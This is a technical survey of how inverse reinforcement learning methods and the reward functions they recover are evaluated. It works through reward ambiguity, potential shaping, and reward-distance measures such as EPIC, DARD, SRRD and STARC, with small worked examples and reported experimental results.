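# How inverse reinforcement learning methods and the rewards they recover are evaluated

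## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers and what could count as success

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a numerical description of an agent's goals, from a record of the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 1998, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell presented three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended it for acquiring a skill from someone who already has it and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. By then economists had spent more than a decade estimating preferences from sequences of choices, under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026)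 surveys the two fields together, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that their standard models coincide when the scale and mean of the random terms are fixed.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can be used to copy someone's skill or to identify their motives, and evidence that it has done one is not necessarily evidence that it has done the other. Much of the disagreement about how to evaluate IRL starts from this difference.

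### Decision processes, policies and demonstrations

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent takes action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For someone driving to work, the states are junctions and the actions are the roads out of each junction. The transition rule gives the junction each road leads to, perhaps with some chance of a diversion. Each road has a negative reward, which is larger in magnitude the more minutes, tolls and hills the road involves.

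A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a trip:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy's value in a state is the average return it earns from that state, and an optimal policy has the highest value in every state. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, without rewards, such as one logged trip. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the IRL problem as taking an MDP without its reward, together with a policy or a set of demonstrations, and finding the reward that best explains the behaviour. By convention, the demonstrator is called "the expert", regardless of skill.

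"Explains" needs a model of how rewards produce behaviour. The simplest assumption is that the expert acts optimally. The common alternative allows for mistakes, or for variety:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect after taking a in s, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and a larger β means the agent chooses more consistently. In the maximum-entropy version of this model, Q also includes a bonus for keeping later choices random. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the agent responds to small random influences the observer cannot see.

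### Why the data never settle the reward

Suppose a driver leaving home can turn right for the motorway or left for the river road. Turning right has a reward of −10, and the motorway leg to the office has a reward of −10. Turning left has a reward of −5, and the river leg has a reward of −20. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is −10 − 9 = −19 by the motorway and −5 − 18 = −23 by the river road, so the driver turns right every morning. An observer sees only the right turns.

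A reward of zero everywhere accounts for this perfectly well, since it makes every policy optimal, turning right included. So does the true reward multiplied by seven. And so does any reward that one can build by potential shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function Φ of the state:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with Φ set to zero at states where the episode ends. When one adds up R′ along a trip, the potential of each intermediate junction enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, and cancels. What remains is −Φ(s₀), the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not move. Give the river junction a potential of 20 and everything else zero. The left turn now earns −5 + 18 = +13, the river leg costs 40, and the route as a whole still returns 13 − 36 = −23. One table describes a driver who mildly dislikes turning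 left, the other a driver who is delighted to, and no number of mornings will tell them apart.

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that positive rescaling and shaping preserve the optimal policy in every environment, and that any other change to the reward may alter it unless one assumes more about the environment. In a single known environment, more changes preserve the optimal policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that the rewards consistent with an optimal expert's behaviour are exactly those that make the same actions best in each state. The feasible set contains all rewards consistent with the expert's policy under a given model of behaviour, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form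 Reward Centroids* (2025) defines it separately for each model.

Using the model that allows for mistakes narrows the set of possible rewards. Under that model, a reward of zero predicts that the driver turns left half the time, and the scale of the reward affects how often the driver takes the worse road. Skalse and colleagues show that when β is known, the reward is determined except for shaping and for moving reward among an action's possible next states while keeping its average fixed. Many rewards still fit the behaviour. According to a lemma in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for any choice of values for each state at each time step before the last, exactly one reward yields both those values and the observed policy. The narrowing also requires the model of behaviour to be right, and Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations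 rarely fit either model exactly.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why shaping that is harmless in a fixed environment can lead to bad decisions when the environment changes. The driver's two tables illustrate this. Roadworks now send the left turn to a detour junction, from which the drive to the office returns −30. Under the true reward, turning left returns −5 − 27 = −32, and the motorway is still best at −19. The shaped table gives the left turn +13 wherever it leads, so turning left returns 13 − 27 = −14, and a planner using that table drives into the detour.

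Storing rewards by next state as well as by turn does not solve the problem. The demonstrator never made the trip from home to the detour junction, so the data don't determine the reward for that trip. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transitions differ from the old ones, a reward of this form that fits the old data perfectly can have any average value.

### Behavioural cloning and the families of IRL methods

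Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, does not infer a reward. It fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output. It is the natural baseline for IRL, because a method that cannot beat it has gained nothing by inferring a reward. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how small errors carry the learner into states the expert seldom visited, where the policy has little data to draw on, so it makes more errors and drifts further. For example, a cloned driver may have learned to turn right at a particular junction, but a driver that has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs also has some guidance at junctions the expert never crossed.

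*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares cloned policies and rewards by size. In a town of 1,000 junctions with four roads out of each, a cloned policy for one destination needs 4,000 numbers, and policies for all destinations need four million. A single reward of 4,000 numbers is enough for all destinations, because a planner can compute the policy for each one from it.

IRL methods differ mainly in how much planning they do for each reward they consider. The older ones solve the planning problem completely every time. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the clearest case. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s, a) of known features, such as minutes and tolls, with the weight vector no longer than 1. The expected return of a policy is then w·μ, where μ lists the discounted feature totals that the policy runs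 up on average. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin falls below a tolerance ε. If the feature totals of the resulting policy lie within ε of the expert's, then

|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ε

for every permitted w, and therefore for the true one, whatever it is. The learner performs almost as well as the expert under a reward that nobody has identified. Maximum-entropy IRL has the same two nested loops but chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, and so does the classical estimator in economics. The price is computation. Rawat and Rust put one sweep of the basic planning calculation at the order of |A||S|² operations, for |A| actions and |S| states, and each candidate reward needs many sweeps.

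Adversarial methods avoid that computation by updating the reward and the policy together in small steps. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, and the adversarial IRL (AIRL) of Fu and colleagues use the same loop. The current policy generates trajectories, and a classifier D, the discriminator, learns to estimate the probability that a given step came from the expert. The output of D becomes the reward, the policy improves a little on that reward, and the loop repeats.

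There is a catch in this for anyone who wants the reward. Once the policy reproduces the expert, the best possible classifier answers one half everywhere, so the reward that GAIL ends with is a constant and has no more content than the reward of zero. Fu and colleagues conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. In AIRL they give the classifier a particular form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

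In AIRL, when D equals one half, f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so f still contains information about the expert. AIRL then splits f into a candidate reward g and a shaping term with its own learned potential, which is meant to absorb the shaping. At the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant if both g and the true reward depend only on the state, and the environment is deterministic and meets a condition on how its states connect. Training may not reach that optimum. Sapora and colleagues add that if a method never finishes optimising any one reward, there is no assurance that a new policy could learn from the final reward. Experiments that retrain from scratch have found such failures.

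A third family of methods recovers a reward without training a classifier against the policy. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes coherent soft imitation learning as fitting a policy to the demonstrations, extracting a reward by comparing that policy with a reference policy, and then training a new policy on the extracted reward. IQ-Learn learns the Q-function directly, then computes the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the action's Q-value. Offline maximum-likelihood methods look for the reward that makes the logged actions most probable, using a fixed log and no further access to the environment. Kang's examples of this setting include the marketing analyst with coupon histories and the health economist with records of physicians' decisions.

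Deriving a fixed reward from the data makes training steadier but doesn't remove the ambiguity. The logarithm of the expert's action probabilities is always a feasible reward under the maximum-entropy model, and a method that returns it explains the behaviour but learns nothing that behavioural cloning would miss.

### Three aims and the uses that need them

What counts as success depends on what the output is for, and Skalse and colleagues make this precise. Let f be the process that turns a reward into data, and g the process that turns a reward into what the user needs. The data are good enough if any two rewards that produce the same data under f also produce the same result under g. Three choices of g cover most of the field.

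The goal of **imitation** is a policy that behaves like the expert in the expert's own environment. Any reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward is good enough, so nearly all the ambiguity is harmless. This is sufficient for predicting taxi routes on familiar trips, or for a robot that repeats one task in one place. Behaving like the expert can mean choosing the same actions or achieving the same return. Arora and Doshi prefer to compare returns under the true reward, because policies that differ in a single important state can have very different results, and two optimal policies can differ with no loss. This comparison is possible only when the true reward is known.

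**Reward recovery** means finding a reward that matches the true one. Anyone who wants to know what the expert cares about needs this, as does the assistant robot in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which must maximise the human's reward without initially knowing it. Two rewards match if they differ only in harmless ways, so their numbers can differ, as −5 and +13 did for the same left turn. Formal distances between rewards are meant to capture this kind of match, but which differences are harmless depends on the use. For example, shaping doesn't affect an economist's ranking of the options open to one person, but it does affect a comparison of how well off two people are if they start in different states, because the leftover −Φ(s₀) differs between them.

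The goal of **reuse** is a reward that can train good policies later, in the same environment or another. Recommending routes for unlogged trips, moving a robot from simulation to the real world, and much of structural economics depend on it. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes, which had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do, so the forecast had to come from estimated preferences. In the original environment, any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one should in principle be enough. Fitting the demonstrations is not enough, because a reward of zero fits an optimal expert's demonstrations but gives a new policy nothing to learn from. In a changed environment, as the detour showed, even a reward with the right optimal policies in the original environment may fail.

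For reuse, unlike the other aims, it also matters how hard a reward is to learn from. If transitions are deterministic and Φ equals the optimal policy's value function, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward, so the learner need not look ahead. A different Φ leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can make it much slower to find. Testing reuse therefore means testing the reward and the learning algorithm together.

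The aims have a rough order, in which the stronger imply the weaker. A reward that matches the true one can be reused, given a capable learner, and a reward that can be reused in the training environment yields a policy about as good as the expert's there. The reverse does not hold. Abbeel and Ng guarantee imitation but say explicitly that they may never recover the expert's reward. It is therefore worth checking what a method's designers set out to do before scoring it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which learns from demonstrators of mixed and unknown skill, trains a scoring model that stands in for a reward but disclaims both reward recovery and transfer. Fu and colleagues claim transfer as the main advantage of AIRL. Returns earned in the training environment would be a fair test of the first method but would not test AIRL's claim to transfer.

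## Comparing two reward functions directly

An experimenter who wrote the true reward can compare it with a recovered reward transition by transition, without training a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes this as an alternative to the usual test, which trains a policy on the recovered reward and scores its behaviour. That score can be low because the training algorithm failed, even if the reward is good, and it doesn't reflect errors in the reward that matter only in a changed environment, as they did for the driver facing roadworks.

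A useful comparison must ignore differences that don't change how policies are ranked, mainly positive rescaling and potential shaping, and detect those that do. Ordinary similarity measures can fail at both tasks.

### Raw correlation

The simplest way to compare two reward functions is to sample transitions, evaluate both functions on each one, and correlate the results. Pearson correlation measures how close the two sets of values are to a linear relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks instead of values. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change either correlation, but shaping can change both.

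An example world has three states, A, B and G. From A the agent can stay or move to B. From B it can move to G or back to A, and once at G it stays there. The original reward function rewards only the move from B to G. The discount factor is 0.9, and the shaped reward uses a potential of 5 at B and 0 elsewhere. The last column shows a different reward function, which gives a small reward for staying at A.

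| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward | Loitering reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| B to G | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| G to G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy under both the true and shaped rewards goes from A to B to G. Under the shaped reward, going from B to G returns −4, while turning back and trying again returns −5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −4.19. From A, moving at once returns 4.5 − 3.6 = 0.9, while waiting a step first returns 0.81. Yet over these five transitions, the Pearson correlation between the two rewards is about −0.46 and the Spearman correlation is about −0.36, so anyone judging by correlation would wrongly conclude that the shaped reward works against the true one.

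The loitering reward has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward, but an agent that optimizes it earns nothing under the true reward. Staying at A forever returns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, while pausing once and then going to G returns only about 0.9 + 0.2, so the agent never leaves A. Correlation counts the error at A only once, even though the agent can collect it at every step.

One possible remedy is to add up the rewards along each episode before correlating. Shaping then cancels except for a term that depends on where the episode starts and, if it is finite, where it ends. Earlier researchers had compared these returns in scatter plots, and Gleave and colleagues turned the comparison into a distance called episode return correlation (ERC). Shaping does not change this distance when all episodes share a starting state and either share a final state or run for ever. With two or more starting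 states, however, Gleave and colleagues show that shaping can push the ERC distance between rewards towards either end of its range. For example, if half the episodes in the three-state world start at A and half at B, and all go straight to G, the true returns are 0.9 and 1, the shaped returns are 0.9 and −4, and the correlation is −1.

### EPIC

The main proposal of Gleave and colleagues, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes the shaping first and correlates afterwards. Its first step converts each reward to a canonical form:

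C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over random states S and S′, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and a random action A, drawn from another. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The term γR(s′, A, S′) cancels the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes a constant. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same canonical form.

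Applying this to the three-state world requires reward values for four moves that are impossible in it: A to G, B to B, G to A and G to B. Suppose the true reward is 0 for these moves, the shaping rule also covers them, and all states are equally likely in the averages. The true and shaped rewards then both become 0.2, 0.57, −0.1, −0.43 and −0.1 on the five listed transitions.

The second step takes the Pearson distance between the canonical rewards:

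D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is their Pearson correlation. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for rewards with no correlation and 1 for exact opposites. Computing ρ requires a coverage distribution, which says how often each transition counts. Gleave and colleagues recommend one that is broad over plausible transitions.

When both rewards depend only on the current state, the canonical form reduces to γ times the reward of the next state, minus a constant, so EPIC depends only on the correlation between the two rewards over next states. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) scores predicted rewards by computing this distance within each trajectory and averaging the results. The average does not change if the predictor uses a different scale or offset for each trajectory, but a planner choosing between trajectories would need these to be consistent.

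#### The regret bound

Regret is the return lost by following the wrong policy. Let π_A and π_B be optimal for rewards R_A and R_B. For finite state and action spaces, Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret under R_A of using π_B is at most

16K ‖R_A‖₂ D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the two policies do. It must be large enough that, for every transition and time step, K times the transition's coverage probability is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition. If the coverage distribution gives zero probability to a transition that one of the policies uses, no K is large enough. A version for continuous spaces replaces K with a distance between distributions and assumes that the rewards vary smoothly.

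The canonical form does not use the transition rule, so the same EPIC distance gives a bound even in an environment where nobody has tried the reward, provided the coverage is adequate there. This is an advantage over training a policy in one environment. But the bound can be very loose. Uniform coverage allows K to be as large as |S|²|A|, which is 18 for three states and two actions. With γ = 0.9, the factor 16K/(1 − γ) is then 2,880, so only a tiny distance rules out a serious loss. This looseness matters in practice. An agent that optimises the loitering reward earns nothing, although that reward's EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.13 with the five transitions weighted equally.

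#### Tests against the two baselines

Besides ERC, Gleave and colleagues built a second baseline, the nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC). It searches all rescaled and shaped versions of one reward for the version numerically closest to the other, then normalises the distance between the two. Except in small environments, this search needs gradient descent, which may not find the closest version.

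In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One reward function gives reward only near the origin, and another is a shaped version of it. The EPIC distance between the two was less than 0.001. The NPEC distance was 0.58 because its search did not find the minimum, and the ERC distance was 0.56 because starting positions vary. For 25 comparisons in this task, a quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023. NPEC took more than eight hours and had much wider intervals. Training policies for the comparison would have taken about four hours with three seeds.

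ERC did better than EPIC where shaping was similar across rewards. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the EPIC distance between every running reward and every backflipping reward was about 0.71. ERC distances were smaller when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel, a real similarity that the EPIC distances did not reflect.

The experiment most relevant to IRL used PointMaze, where a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards by regression on true reward values, by comparing pairs of trajectories, and by AIRL with and without actions as inputs. They also wrote a deceptive reward, Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a rarely visited spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, then trained new policies on each reward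 and scored them by the true reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward | EPIC, random policy | EPIC, expert policy | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
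| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order under all three distributions, and every distance changed by less than a factor of two. The baselines, NPEC and ERC, varied far more. Under NPEC, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was with random coverage, but only twice as far with expert coverage. Under ERC, the same ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

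The distances also separate the rewards that trained good policies from those that did not, even in the changed maze. This is good evidence that the distances can detect failed rewards, but weak evidence that they can rank rewards more finely. The four learned rewards fall into two groups, and within the better group, the reward further from the true reward did better in the changed maze. The comparison also favours regression and preferences, which trained on batches drawn from the coverage distribution with labels based on the true reward, while AIRL had only expert demonstrations.

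Mirage's measured distance from the true reward depends heavily on the coverage distribution. A random policy seldom reaches the deceptive spot and an expert has no reason to go there, so under either distribution Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. The distance rises to 0.397 only under the mixture, which switches between the two policies and often gets round the wall and then wanders. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats a reward as a black box has this limitation, including training a policy on it.

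### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC averages over pairs of states drawn independently, so it includes transitions the agent cannot make. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because those transitions might be possible in another environment. But a learned reward has not been trained on impossible transitions, so its values for them can be arbitrary.

An extreme case in the three-state world is a reward that equals the shaped reward on all five possible transitions and is 0 on the four impossible ones. Every policy earns exactly what it earns under the shaped reward, so this reward is as good as the true reward in this world. Yet its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.78, greater than that of a reward uncorrelated with the true one.

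Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, change the canonical form to use a model of the environment's transitions. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ a state that can follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as EPIC's. Shaping still cancels, and the first two averages use only possible moves. The last term may not, because it joins a successor of s to a successor of s′, and the second need not be reachable from the first. Wulfe and colleagues argue that such pairs are at least close to possible in physical environments. In the three-state world they are not close enough: with both actions equally likely, DARD puts the reward with the zeros 0.71 from the truth.

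#### Where DARD helps and where it fails

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers to a goal among moving balls, and in Reacher, where a simulated arm reaches for a target. One of their rewards, "feasibility", equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and random noise on impossible ones. The table shows their Reacher results using coverage from a random policy. The last column shows the true return of policies trained on each reward, averaged over five seeds.

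| Reward | DARD | EPIC | Raw Pearson distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.369 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0.000 | 0.529 | 0.368 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.371 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 0.370 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the preference reward above the regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much return. DARD ranks the two correctly, but its distances differ only slightly (0.050 for the regression reward and 0.064 for the preference reward) given that the returns were 82.3 and 32.8. The two methods disagree more in Bouncing Balls, where the regression reward is 0.690 from the true reward under EPIC and 0.028 under DARD. Policies trained on that regression reward did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. Wulfe and colleagues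 deliberately made this environment hard for EPIC by choosing input features that make a learned reward inaccurate on impossible moves. Replacing DARD's supplied transition model with a learned one made little difference in most cases.

None of the learned rewards in these two experiments came from IRL, so the results apply to recovered rewards only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable for impossible moves, because an IRL method has no demonstrations of them either.

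DARD works poorly when nearby transitions have nearly equal rewards, because it compares each reward with those around it and the remaining differences are mostly noise. In PointMaze with random coverage, Wulfe and colleagues found a DARD distance of 0.195 for a regression reward, compared with an EPIC distance of 0.015. When they made each time step five times as long, so that neighbouring transitions differed more, the DARD distance fell to 0.016 and the EPIC distance to 0.006. Smooth rewards and short time steps are common in robotics, which limits DARD in one of the fields where it would be most useful.

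#### Missing transitions

A finite sample also omits transitions that are possible. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 transitions if every pair of cells counts, but an agent moving one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. The sample-based estimate of EPIC sums the rewards of the transitions in the sample but divides by the number there would be if none were missing, so a missing reward counts as zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the effect in a world of eight states, using random shapings of a constant reward, for which the canonical value should always be 0. The standard deviation of EPIC's estimate was 0 with every transition present, 2.84 with about a third missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

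Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds averages based on the successors that the sample contains. Assuming that few of the transitions that follow the environment's dynamics are missing, they prove an upper limit on the relative error from leftover shaping that is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. In grid and ball worlds with 400 positions, SRRD recognised shaped copies of a reward from smaller samples than EPIC or DARD needed.

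Nyanhongo and colleagues also applied the distances to rewards recovered by IRL. They inferred rewards from sets of trajectories by several agents, then tried to identify the agent behind each reward from the nearest labelled rewards. Across 28 combinations of domain and reward type, including hand-written rewards, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. The gains on recovered rewards were often small. For AIRL rewards in the combat game StarCraft II, accuracy was 75.1% with no canonical form, 75.3% with EPIC, 78.1% with DARD and 77.0% with SRRD. High accuracy means that one agent's rewards resemble each other more than they resemble another agent's. This is a test of consistency, and all the rewards could still be far from what the agents were optimising.

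### STARC and worst-case regret

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) set out to define a distance between reward functions that is small exactly when replacing one with the other can do little harm. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of such distances, all computed in the same three steps.

1. **Canonicalise.** Apply a linear map that gives two rewards the same form exactly when they differ by shaping, by moving reward among an action's possible next states without changing its average, or by both.
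2. **Normalise.** Divide the result by its size under some norm, unless it is zero, so that positive scaling drops out.
3. **Measure.** Take a distance between the two normalised rewards, using a norm or a metric that stays within constant factors of one.

Their most practical canonical form is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here S′ is drawn from the environment's transition distribution, and V is the value function of any fixed policy under R, such as one that acts at random. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the change in the reward. Since S′ is always a possible next state, the rewards R assigns to impossible transitions have no effect.

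The three-state world shows how the methods differ. The VAL column below uses a policy that picks each of the two actions with equal probability. It uses half the Euclidean distance so that its maximum is 1, as in the other columns.

| Reward compared with the truth | Best policy | Raw Pearson distance | EPIC | DARD | VAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | Goes to G | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped, with zeros on impossible moves | Goes to G | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0 |
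| Loitering | Stays at A | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

#### An upper and a lower bound

Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward R₁. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every STARC distance d there is a constant U such that any replacement of this kind satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

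The bracket is the gap between the best and worst returns under R₁, so the bound limits the share of the available return that the replacement can lose. They call this property soundness. They also prove completeness, which means that there is a constant L > 0 such that, for any two rewards, some replacement loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). A large distance therefore means that at least one change of policy is harmful under R₁ but does not lower the return under R₂. A distance of zero means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

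Both bounds have a geometric explanation. If each policy is represented by the discounted frequency with which it makes each transition, the policies form a polytope, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which return increases. The worst possible loss from optimizing one reward in place of another grows with the angle between their directions, after removing the parts of each direction along which policies cannot differ. Every STARC distance is within constant factors of that angle.

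Any other distance with both properties therefore agrees with every STARC distance to within constant factors. Skalse and colleagues call this "essentially a complete answer" to how one should measure the difference between rewards. That is too strong as practical guidance, because the constant factors can be large, and even two distances that agree to within a factor of three may rank two recovered rewards in opposite orders.

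#### Faults in EPIC and DARD

An earlier workshop paper, *A general framework for reward function distances*, had already called EPIC and DARD ad hoc. Skalse and colleagues set out the faults in detail. EPIC's regret bound scales with the size of the reward, ‖R‖₂, rather than with how much return a policy can gain or lose. A reward can have large values and still give all policies nearly the same return, so a loss that is tiny relative to ‖R‖₂ may be the largest loss possible. EPIC has no bound of the STARC kind that would rule this out. It also has no lower bound, since two rewards can be a positive EPIC distance apart and still rank every policy identically.

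Gleave and colleagues accepted the lack of a lower bound on regret because no reward distance can provide one in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same return, so regret is zero for any pair of rewards. STARC's lower bound does not contradict this, because STARC fixes the environment first.

One objection to DARD is that its canonical form is generally not a shaped version of the original reward, because the last term depends on s and s′ jointly and a potential cannot. Applying the formula twice can also give a different result from applying it once, and Wulfe and colleagues prove no regret bound. Skalse and colleagues also construct an environment with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle, whatever it does. They compare two rewards that are 0 on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. All policies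 are equally good under both rewards, but the DARD distance between the two rewards is positive.

#### Experiments and costs

To check whether the theory helps in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random worlds with 32 states and four actions, compared 49,152 pairs of rewards, and correlated each distance with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL with the same Euclidean norm. Replacing that norm with a sum of absolute values raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm can matter more than the canonical form. With norms based on the largest entry, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052. These worlds suit STARC because the transition rule is known exactly and does not change.

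Estimates are less accurate in continuous environments. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a VAL distance on a scale from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward scored 0.90, though its distance should have been 0. A reward with a second target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negated true reward 1.71. The order is right, but without the shaped copy for comparison, a distance of 0.90 would look like serious disagreement. They attribute the error to summing absolute values, which makes all noise add to the distance.

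Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating a value function takes repeated calculation, which comparing rewards directly was mainly meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues answer that the policy stays fixed, so it only has to be evaluated, not improved, and that sampled transitions are enough. Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than training one but harder than computing EPIC's averages, and each new reward needs its own value function.

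### Choices that affect the result

The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends these distances for offline evaluation when true rewards are available. Using them still requires choosing which transitions to count, which dynamics to assume and what kind of error to care about.

Recent papers that use EPIC often compute it on transitions from a competent policy. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) does this to compare rewards learned from images. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, its method's distances from hand-written rewards are 0.47 to 0.54, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for the other methods. Distances of 0.47 to 0.54 correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 between canonical rewards, which is still a loose match, while some of the other methods' distances correspond to no correlation. Successful rollouts also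 contain few of the mistakes that a new policy makes while learning, so a low distance on them does not show how the reward treats those mistakes.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports the most direct challenge to EPIC as a predictor of policy performance. It studies methods in which language models write reward code, train policies on it and revise it. For each round, it measured the EPIC distance between the best reward and the benchmark's own reward, over 1,024 transitions from a competent policy. On ten robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods produced rewards about 0.2 from the benchmark's, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But within a task, distance had almost no relation to the trained policy's score. The pooled Spearman correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on four other simulated control tasks, though it reached 0.4 in one direction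 or the other on single tasks.

This is consistent with the regret bound, which concerns optimal policies and allows large losses at moderate distances. The policies had a limited training budget, so a reward further from the benchmark's could produce a better policy if it was easier to learn from. Most candidates were also much closer to the benchmark's reward than chance, which leaves less variation for a correlation to detect. EPIC separated rewards that work from rewards that fail badly in PointMaze, but the 2026 result suggests that it is a poor guide to choosing among decent ones. The rewards in the 2026 study came from language models, so it did not test whether the same holds for recovered rewards.

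The choice of dynamics depends on where someone will use the reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of two grid rewards, Path and Cliff, that have the same optimal policy when moves always succeed. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a lower-reward route to avoid a large penalty. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, but a test in the grid without slipping could find no difference between them. Skalse and colleagues suggest computing STARC with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used, which works if those dynamics can be sampled.

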